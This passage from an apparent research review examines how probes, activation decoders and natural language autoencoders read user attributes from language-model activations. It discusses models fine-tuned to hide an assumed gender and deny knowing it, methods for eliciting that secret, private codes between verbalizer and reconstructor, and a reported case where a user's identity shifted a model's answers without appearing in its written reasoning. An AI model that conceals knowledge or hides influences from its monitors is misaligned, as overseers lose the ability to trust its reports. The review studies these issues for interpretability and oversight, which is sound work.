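Here Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains among inputs with the same simple description. If knowing O removes 60% of the variation on average, the floor is 0.6. The ceiling has the same formula, with the full input in place of O. For categorical properties, Garg uses accuracy instead.

A probe has almost no room to show that the model worked something out when the user's text either states the answer or gives no clue to it. If users write their age in figures, word counts alone can predict it about as well as any probe could. If they only ask for directions to a museum, no reader could tell their age from the text, so a probe could do little better than word counts.

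Garg tested the idea on small transformers that had learned to combine several simulated studies into one estimate. The right weighting depends on how much the studies' true effects differ, which the model has to infer from their results. When the studies were noisier, a probe's R² for the total weight (on a log scale) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the model was still extracting about the same share of the information in them. Conditional probing alone would have suggested that the model was extracting a smaller share, because the gain dropped from 0.58 to 0.31.

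*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version of the rule and counts only the points by which a probe beats the strongest text-only baseline. This leaves out the ceiling, but it's much better than reporting the probe's score alone.

### The role-played users again

Garg used the conversations released by Chen and colleagues to compute floors for all four of their attributes. The simple description of each conversation consisted of its single words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters, with less weight on those that appear in many conversations. Garg trained a linear classifier on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

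| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Probe after the appended sentence | Probe at the end of the user's message | Floor when training on GPT-3.5 and testing on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

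Every probe that reads after the appended sentence ("I think the gender of this user is") scores within the floor's interval, and all those that read at the end of the user's message score below the floor itself. The user's turns alone give floors of 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues are in what the invented users write and don't depend on the assistant's replies.

Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender this gives

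U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The published value of U, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.27. This is weak evidence that the probe recovers a quarter of what the wording leaves open, because the two-point difference between the probe and the floor amounts to about ten of the 480 test conversations. Moving the floor within its interval would put U anywhere between 0 and 0.45. For education, a probe about one point below the floor gets a U of −0.24. With so little room above the floor, U is mostly noise, and Garg relies on the raw comparison.

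The rise in accuracy with depth, which Chen and colleagues cited as evidence that their probes do more than pick up the raw text, could come from telltale words alone. Their probes use activations at the last token of an appended sentence, which is the same in every conversation about a given attribute. Information about the user can reach that token only through attention, so accuracy would rise from chance in the same way even if attention carried only those words.

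The scores therefore neither establish nor refute that Llama-2-Chat represents its users' age or gender. Two classifiers can reach 0.94 in different ways, and a probe would score about the same on these conversations whether the model represented the user in detail or only passed along the user's words.

The last column of the table shows a harder test, in which the word-count classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and then labeled Llama-2-Chat's. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style. This is plausible for socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on GPT-3.5's. For age, the same comparison gives 0.93 and 0.88. For gender, it gives 0.77 and 0.76, so the drop from 0.92 mostly means that Llama-2-Chat's invented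 users reveal less about their gender.

On this harder split, a gender probe could beat the floor by up to 0.24, which is enough to make the comparison informative. Garg computed only the floor for this split, not a probe's score. If a gender probe fitted to GPT-3.5's conversations still scored 0.94 on Llama-2-Chat's, that would be good evidence that it was picking up more than word counts.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the user

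A probe can also score well for the wrong reason when the groups it compares come from different sources. If most of the teenagers in a dataset come from one collection of chats and most of the adults from another, a probe for age can succeed by detecting which collection a chat came from. Similarly, a probe meant to distinguish tests from real use can succeed by detecting differences in prompt format.

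A linear probe can often identify which public collection a real chat came from. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven public collections. They deleted identifying markers, such as the placeholders that one collection substitutes for names, and replaced every assistant reply with the same phrase. A linear probe on activations from the open model Qwen2.5-7B still identified the correct collection 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. The remaining signal must come from the users' own messages.

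To find out what reveals which collection a conversation came from, they varied the classifier's input for three of the collections (WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat), where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User messages, with markers removed | 72.5% |
| The same, plus the assistant's replies | 94.2% |
| The same, with the markers restored | 78.7% |
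| User messages in lower case | 71.9% |
| Only the first user message | 68.8% |
| Only the number of turns and of user words | 38.8% |

The assistant's replies are the strongest clue to which collection a conversation came from, presumably because different collections recorded different chatbots. Without them, most of the remaining signal is already in the user's opening request, and length contributes little. The classifier scored 65.3% with only 400 training conversations per collection.

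Balancing the data by hand removes little of the signal that identifies which collection a conversation came from. Suh and Chang selected subsets with the same mix of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up, turn counts and message lengths. Accuracy at telling pairs of collections apart dropped by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing gives 50%. Matching two groups of users on topic and length therefore doesn't rule out that a probe is detecting the source.

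Suh and Chang also found that these signatures partly carry over to simulated users. They fine-tuned one language model per collection to write the user's side of a conversation, then gave pairs of these simulators the same goals and the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations identified which collection a simulator was trained on with 59.3% to 75.1% accuracy across ten pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On real conversations from the same pairs, its accuracy was 62.8% to 97.1%.

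This experiment shows that a simulated user keeps some habits of the conversations it was trained on, even when its goals are fixed. Probes trained on simulated users can learn those habits too. Because the labels are collections, the experiment doesn't show how well a probe for age or gender would transfer from real people to simulated ones.

### When word counts stop working

Other probes beat a text-only baseline by much more. Garg examined probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 to detect whether a statement is true. But on two datasets of number comparisons, word counts alone reach 0.97 and 0.99, so a high probe score there means little. The informative test is to train the probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another.

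Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, both plain and negated, and tested them on negated statements about Spanish words and their English translations. Nothing a word-count classifier learns from the city statements helps it judge translations, so its accuracy is 0.50, which is chance. The probes reached 0.96 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.99 on the 70-billion one. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.92 and 0.98, and telltale words can't explain these scores. But when the probe for the larger model was trained on plain city statements alone and tested on negated ones, it scored 0.37, worse than chance.

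For other properties, the score from words alone varies a lot. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that counting words and word pairs identified harmful requests with accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, nearly matching the probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC on one model and 0.03 to 0.08 on another.

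The gap was wider for sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word counts, and points to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Word counts also do poorly on unfamiliar data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probes on other datasets.

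### What data could decide

The test text has to contain cues to the user's attributes, but in a form that a classifier using simple text features can't exploit, even when trained on the same data as the probe. A probe that succeeds on such text must be drawing on something the model added, either knowledge from its training or an inference from combined facts. Removing every cue would leave the probe nothing to find, because activations hold no information about the user that the prompt lacks.

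A probe for age could be trained on messages that mention ordinary signs of age, such as school years and pensions. It could then be tested on messages that indicate age through events absent from the training data, such as "I started school the year the Berlin Wall came down". A reader who knows when the Wall fell can work out that the writer is in her early forties in 2026. A word-count classifier would do no better than chance, because the phrase never appeared in its training data.

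Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment with names, from the previous section, comes close to this design. Their probes learned from stated genders and then classified first names almost perfectly. A text classifier that has learned words like "man" and "woman" has little basis for classifying "Connor", so the floor should be near chance, though it would be worth computing. This result is better evidence that activations carry a gender association than any score on the role-played conversations.

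Another test is to use requests whose surface wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) included 220 of these when probing models for the capabilities that a request calls for. On these requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers. An equivalent set for gender could include messages about bridesmaids' dresses from men who sew them for a living.

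The result still depends on the choice of floor. Garg shows this with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe for the colour on each square scored 0.74. A floor based only on the square's position and the move number scored 0.62, which gives the probe a U of 0.33. A floor that also included who placed each disc, but ignored the flips, scored 0.80, and U dropped to −0.30. For text, a floor based on word counts is weak, while one based on a large language model is strong and may itself infer the user's age. If it does, that inference doesn't count in the probe's favour. Garg recommends fixing the floor before looking at the probe's score, and reporting results for several floors when no single choice is obvious.

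Probes that succeed on constructed messages may also fail on ordinary conversation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that probes trained on explicit user cues were nearly perfect on similar examples but failed on the beliefs that models form about users in natural conversations. A convincing test would therefore include real chats by people who report their own attributes, with every group drawn from the same collection and a text-only baseline computed on the same split.

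## Can activations be read in plain language instead of by a fixed classifier?

A probe measures only the property that its training labels describe. Chen and colleagues' probes estimate age, gender, education and socioeconomic status for every user, including one who writes mostly about a recent bereavement. To detect bereavement, a researcher would have to think of it beforehand, collect labelled conversations and train another probe. Each probe also has a fixed set of possible answers, such as Black and White for Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's race probe.

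An activation decoder has neither restriction. It is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in ordinary text. But the decoder can make things up, and it can guess from its own knowledge rather than from the activations.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, used no training. They insert an activation into an unmodified copy of the model, in place of a word, and let the copy continue the text. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, describe these methods as often brittle, because activations from a middle layer look unlike the word vectors that the copy normally receives. They trained the copy to handle them. Working with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they produced each training example as follows:

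1. They put an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, in front of an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is.
2. They had another language model write questions and answers about the effect of the instruction. Asked how the assistant will speak, the correct answer is "Like a pirate".
3. They ran the prompt through the original model and recorded the residual stream at layer 15.
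4. They inserted the recorded vectors at the bottom of the copy, where it would normally receive word vectors, and added the question as text.
5. They adjusted the copy's weights to make the correct answer more probable.

In some examples, Pan and colleagues withheld the vectors recorded at the instruction, because otherwise the decoder could have learned to pick out the word "pirate" from them and ignore everything else. Attention still carries some information about the instruction to the vectors at the question about the sky. The dataset had 16,732 examples, covering personas, goals and facts stated in the prompt.

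The trained decoder can answer questions it wasn't trained on. In one test, it received activations from a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and had to name the country's currency. It was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a linear probe trained for that task. Across six kinds of fact, it beat the probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points, though a probe was better at identifying athletes' playing positions.

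A decoder's answers are hard to interpret because they may draw on the decoder's own knowledge. If the activation only identifies Italy, the decoder can still supply the euro, which a linear probe can't do. Similarly, suppose a user writes "I'm a midwife" and a researcher asks the decoder for the user's gender. The decoder may answer "female" because the original model had inferred it, or because the activation encodes "midwife" and the decoder made the inference.

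### Broader training and a narrower channel

In December 2025 two papers changed this recipe in different ways. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. They combined 64,000 of Pan and colleagues' examples with 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, and with 600,000 examples in which the decoder had to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. This last task needs no labels, so any text will do. They also varied the layer and the number of tokens, and changed how the activation enters the decoder. Instead of replacing the vector h at a placeholder token, they added the recorded activation v to it, rescaled to the same length:

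h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the decoder on the user's gender. They used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer every user as though they were a man, or as though they were a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They recorded activations while the model processed questions such as "What gender do you have on file for me?" and asked the decoder whether the gender was male or female. The decoder was right 97.0% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when it received activations from only the last ten tokens.

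The prompts contained no clue to the gender, so the information must have come from the model's fine-tuned weights. The test is easier than reading a real user's gender, though, because each model had been fine-tuned to assume a single gender for every user.

In a second, harder test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, with the details shuffled so that a person's country or favourite food couldn't be guessed from their name. They then recorded activations on sentences such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the decoder for the details. Decoders for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time but dropped to near chance on yes-or-no questions, so the activations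 may not have encoded these facts very robustly.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the decoder receives. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 that match most strongly. The decoder answers questions from those 16. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor its selection to a particular answer. The encoder learned its concepts from web text, where it was trained to pass on whatever helped the decoder predict the next 16 tokens.

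Huang and colleagues then trained the decoder on 78 user attributes, such as employment and marital status, and tested it on gender and age, which they had left out of the training. The labels came from an earlier study at their lab, Transluce, and recorded what the model's answers assumed about the user. After the encoder had trained on 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder with access to the entire activation. Both could therefore read attributes for which they had no labelled examples.

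The narrow channel lets anyone look up which concepts were active for a given answer. When the system prompt included the fact that the user was a woman and she asked about brain fog, the active concepts included one for female nouns and pronouns. In a conversation with a male user, the relevant concepts were for the names Jeff and Luis. These concepts fit the answers, but getting from "Luis" to an assumption about the user takes some interpretation.

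A decoder may offer no advantage over a simple linear probe if a researcher already knows which property to look for and has labels for it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained their decoders further on specific tasks, but the decoders consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### Natural language autoencoders

The decoders described so far need someone to ask the right question, and their training relies partly on cases where researchers know the answer. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method that needs no questions or known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description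 alone. Each description is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

Both models start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer where the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way up in most of the experiments. It processes the description, and a learned linear transformation turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation. With h for the original activation, z for the description and R(z) for the reconstruction, training minimises

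loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The researchers rescale all activations to length 1, and report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If returning h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

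Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training with a warm start, because a verbalizer that is an unmodified copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation as input and produces nonsense. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The lists are one model's guesses about what another might be computing, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

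The main training uses reinforcement learning and no lists. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and each description gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original. Training makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reproduce the original activations. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The autoencoders in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

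The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept increasing. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it kept the later descriptions in ordinary English, though the writing got worse as training went on.

The method takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

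### What the descriptions contain about users

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. They used this and four other tests to compare autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at different stages of training. Performance improved with training for all three models, although some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86%.

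These results show that training for reconstruction also makes the descriptions more informative, but not that the activations reveal anything beyond what is in the text. The researchers expect that a language model given the full conversation would score highly on all five tests.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared how well Qwen could predict real writers' age group or first language from their text and from descriptions of a model's activations on that text. They used 901 blog posts by people in three age groups and 849 English essays by people with nine different first languages, leaving out any that stated or directly implied the answer. They ran these through Qwen3-8B and generated descriptions of its activations at several random positions. They worded the question in 32 ways, and Qwen did better from the descriptions with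 nearly all of them.

Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the activations contain knowledge about the writer that Qwen doesn't report when asked. That is plausible, but the verbalizer may have contributed some of it. Its warm start used lists written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, so it may have learned to guess things about writers that an ordinary copy of Qwen wouldn't. For these attributes, the descriptions revealed more than Qwen would report, but less than a strong reader could get from the texts, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better reading the texts than Qwen did with the descriptions.

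Age was harder to read than first language. The descriptions stopped becoming more informative about age after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the improvements to the method helped. Age was also harder for Opus 4.8 to infer, so the posts may contain little evidence of it.

### The replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. During Anthropic's safety checks before the model's release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on a conversation that ended in a Russian reply. The resulting descriptions portrayed the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian.

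The descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before the user's mention of vodka, so that word can't have prompted those references. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then counted how often the descriptions for five conversations mentioned each language. The conversations had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The right language would not have stood out if the verbalizer had been naming foreign languages at random.

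This suggested that somebody might have translated prompts into English for the training data but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's "real" language from subtle signs and reply in it. The researchers searched the data and found examples that matched this explanation.

The discovery is good evidence that the descriptions reflected something real, because they led to a specific prediction that turned out to be correct. It doesn't establish exactly what the model represented. The count covered only language names, so it would have been the same if the activations encoded "the reply will be in Russian" and nothing about the user. The paper also doesn't report the first languages of the people who wrote the five prompts. The researchers regard the cues as spurious, so the descriptions reflect the model's assumption about a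 user, which may well have been false.

Probes are also likely to miss this kind of finding, because few people would have thought to train one for whether an English-speaking user is secretly a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point about decoders that answer questions, since asking whether the user is Russian already suggests the answer.

### Invented details

Plain-language descriptions of activations often contain false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example involving a rhyme about a man and a carrot. According to the description, the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it didn't.

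Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of activations and compare them with the original text. They report that a substantial share of the claims were false, and that this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were related to the text in this way. Similarly, a description might correctly identify a user as a worried parent but include a made-up age for the child.

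A high reconstruction score doesn't rule out such errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies the activation, and a false description can do that too. Similarly, "the doctor by the window" may direct you to the right party guest even if she is a nurse.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the details affect the reconstruction score. Using a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. But a probe also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as it recovered the general topic. The details were mostly missing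 from the activations, and since they hardly affected the reward, training did little to stop the verbalizer from filling them in.

False details can also be useful to the reconstructor. In small models trained on template stories, where Dingeto knew every fact, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard runs. The verbalizer consistently used a false word, and the reconstructor relied on it to rebuild the activation. This reliance mostly disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But a faithful paraphrase preserves false claims, so their test could miss codes like those Dingeto found.

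Repetition is a better guide to which claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be correct. One likely reason is that the verbalizer picks its words partly at random, so an invented name tends to change between descriptions, while a theme encoded in the activations recurs. Bauer and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked a decoder for a secret word that a model had been trained to hide. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced such an answer. Repetition doesn't protect against decoder bias, which would produce the same error every time.

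Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove the verbalizer's errors through training, with Claude Opus 4.8 rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the verbalizer vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy mentioned only a "likely university setting". Applying the reward just in a short final phase made the claims considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

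Anyone can check claims about the text by reading it. Claims about what the model represents need other evidence, such as the changed prompt and the search of the training data in the Russian case. Another test is to edit the description and see whether the model's output changes to match. In the rhyme about the carrot, descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. To check a claim about a user, a researcher could also train a probe for the attribute in the description. This would combine the open-ended search of a decoder with the simplicity of a linear classifier.

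### Who makes the inference?

A decoder's description can be true of the user and still misrepresent the model if the decoder drew the conclusion itself, as it might with the midwife. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the usual objection to such methods is a version of this problem, in which a decoder reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that existing tests of decoders can be solved from the transcript alone, and that decoders often report their own knowledge instead of the model's. It adds that a verbalizer shares the assumptions of the model it describes because it starts as a copy of that model. It would therefore tend to make the same stereotyped guess about a midwife as the model, which makes it especially hard to tell which of the two produced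 the guess.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode. They suspect this is less of a problem than when someone asks the model a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives a single activation and can't combine clues from across the conversation. This limits what it can infer, but one activation may already hold several clues, and a single word like "midwife" is enough to prompt a guess based on a stereotype.

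*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and another answers questions about the reconstructed text without ever receiving the activation. If the reconstructed text contains "my husband" and the answer is "a woman", the second model clearly made the inference. This makes the answer easier to check, but a conclusion the original model had drawn would be lost unless it appeared in the reconstructed text.

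The best evidence that decoders can report something the model added comes from Karvonen and colleagues' tests, in which neither the text nor common stereotypes revealed the answer. Decoders were almost always right about gender when a model assumed the same one for all its users, and right 14% to 35% of the time about the details attached to a name. A similar test for ordinary user attributes would need a model with unusual associations, such as one fine-tuned to treat midwives as men. A decoder trained on the original model would be reporting the fine-tuned model's assumption if it described a midwife as a man, and probably its own assumption if it still described her as a woman.

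## Does a readout show the real user or the model's guess?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to rebuild a carburettor, and the chatbot answers as if she were a man. A gender probe could be right about her by outputting "woman" or right about the chatbot's assumption by outputting "man", and which it learns to do depends on its training labels. If the labels are users' own reports of their gender, training favours any feature of the activations that tends to go with being a woman, such as a turn of phrase, even if that feature has no effect on the chatbot's answers. If the labels record what the chatbot assumed, training favours whatever goes with that assumption, including the mention of a carburettor.

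Researchers can measure how much activations reveal about people by checking how often a probe is right about the user, but to explain a piece of advice, they need to know what the model assumed. The model's assumption was hard to distinguish from the truth about the user in the role-played conversations, because nearly all the cues an invented woman gave pointed to a woman.

A probe can even describe people more accurately than the model's own answers do. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), Mistral-7B predicted how groups of Americans, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, had answered Pew survey questions. A probe on a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model did. Yet naming a different group in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. The probe had trained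 on real results for other groups, so it may partly have learned how Americans answer in general. It recovered almost none of the differences between groups on individual questions.

### Finding out what the model assumes

Users can report their own gender or age, but researchers have to infer the model's assumptions from its behaviour. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this by continuing the conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute. If someone who has never mentioned a country asks where to renew a driving licence, and the model recommends a renewal centre in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. This assumption is the model's revealed belief about the user's country, whether or not it is correct.

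One answer can be ambiguous, so Choi and colleagues combine several. A second language model judges which value of the attribute each answer assumes and gives every value a probability. With k answers, the combined probability of a value a is

p(a) = (p₁(a) + … + pₖ(a)) / k

and the revealed belief is the value with the highest p. If the judge gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 after an answer that recommends a dress and 0.5 after one about hiking boots, the combined probability is 0.7.

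Choi and colleagues used this method to build training data for 80 categories of user attribute, from gender to how often the user exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For every value, language models wrote system prompts that reveal it, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and user questions whose best answer depends on it. The researchers kept a pair of prompt and question only if the subject model's answers reflected the intended value, and reflected it more strongly than its answers with an empty system prompt. By default, Llama answers as if users live in the United States, so without this comparison, an answer suited to an American would be little evidence that the system prompt had an effect.

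About 79,000 of 399,000 pairs passed the filter for Llama-3.1-8B, and 110,000 of 422,000 passed for the 70B version. Some of the rejected pairs were poor examples. In the rest, the system prompt described the user but the answer didn't reflect it, so even an attribute stated in the prompt is an unreliable label for what the model assumes.

Choi and colleagues then trained LatentQA decoders, which answer questions about activations in ordinary text, to report the assumed value. The decoders received activations only from the user's question, so they couldn't copy the system prompt. Decoders trained on unfiltered pairs generally read the model's assumptions no better than those trained on filtered pairs, and often worse. However, the filter also removed low-quality examples, which may be why it helped.

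### Real conversations

The more informative test used PRISM, the collection of real conversations whose participants reported their own attributes. Here, the follow-up question biased the answers. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. Asking for a Wikipedia-style information box about the user or an obituary worked better for gender in the 8B model. They kept only the conversations in which both requests produced the same gender, whether or not it was correct. For other attributes, and for the 70B model, every request they tried gave heavily biased answers. Their comparison of true attributes with revealed beliefs therefore covers only gender in the smaller 8B model.

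The 8B decoder matched the participants' own gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief 73% of the time. If both figures come from the same conversations, the model's revealed belief was wrong in at least 12% of them, because the decoder's two scores can't differ by more than the share of conversations in which the two labels disagree.

The decoder also predicted the model's revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM participants' true gender, even though the decoder was trained only on synthetic prompts. Choi and colleagues point out that researchers commonly train probes on true attributes and interpret the output as what the model believes.

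If the model mostly assumed one gender, a decoder that always named that gender could also score 73%. The gap between 61% and 73% is better evidence than the 73% alone that the decoder follows the model's guess.

### Why not just ask?

Asking the model about the user is simpler than reading its activations. On PRISM, when Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the user's gender, its answer matched the gender the participant reported 56% of the time, compared with 61% for the decoder. For other attributes, asking often worked well, particularly when the question included a list of options.

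The gap was larger for the 70B model. Its decoder had an accuracy of 0.47, compared with 0.26 for asking the model an open question and 0.06 for asking a multiple-choice one. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. But picking at random among three genders would score about 0.33, so the 0.06 probably reflects how the model handles a sensitive question more than what it assumes about the user.

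The decoder's 0.47 is also poor, since Neplenbroek and colleagues calculated that always choosing the most common gender in PRISM would score 0.498. The labels for the 70B model were the participants' true genders, so these figures don't show which method recovers the model's own assumption more accurately.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by training models to assume the user was a particular gender. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions with answers suited to one gender. For example, they trained one version to answer a question about daily iron intake with the 18 mg appropriate for most women under 50, and the other with the 8 mg appropriate for men. They also trained both versions to deny knowing the user's gender. Karvonen and colleagues later used these models to test their decoders.

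The first version treats every user as a woman. If half of its users are men, a readout that perfectly captures this assumption will give the wrong gender for half of its users.

Cywiński and colleagues had a smaller model guess which gender the fine-tuned model had learned to assume. Given only the replies to direct questions about the user's gender, it was right 50.5% of the time, about chance. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when it also received descriptions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into many learned features. With these descriptions, accuracy was 85.4% on ordinary questions about health and habits. When the features came from the original Gemma, which had not been trained to assume a gender, accuracy was 50.0%.

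The most successful methods didn't use the activations. Starting the model's reply with a phrase that the secret would complete gave 95.5%. Having the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply, gave 97.7%. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they wrote the start of Llama-2-Chat's reply.

Huang and colleagues report that their decoder also outperformed direct prompting, but asking the model a plain question is a weak baseline. A fair comparison would include writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model finish it. Cywiński and colleagues caution that the secrets they studied came from one simple round of fine-tuning, and that assumptions a model picks up in ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to extract by any method.

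Asking a model about its user can also show that it recognises them without showing what effect this has. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the identities of 280 people through an e-mail address and a short note in stored memory. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements of 61% to 71% of the famous people among them.

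In a separate task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would act that way. Its stated confidence was 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than for ordinary users. But across 14,066 trials with the two models, an automated judge found an explicit mention of the user's identity in the available reasoning only 0.84% of the time, so someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed nearly all of these effects.

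### Editing the activations through the decoder

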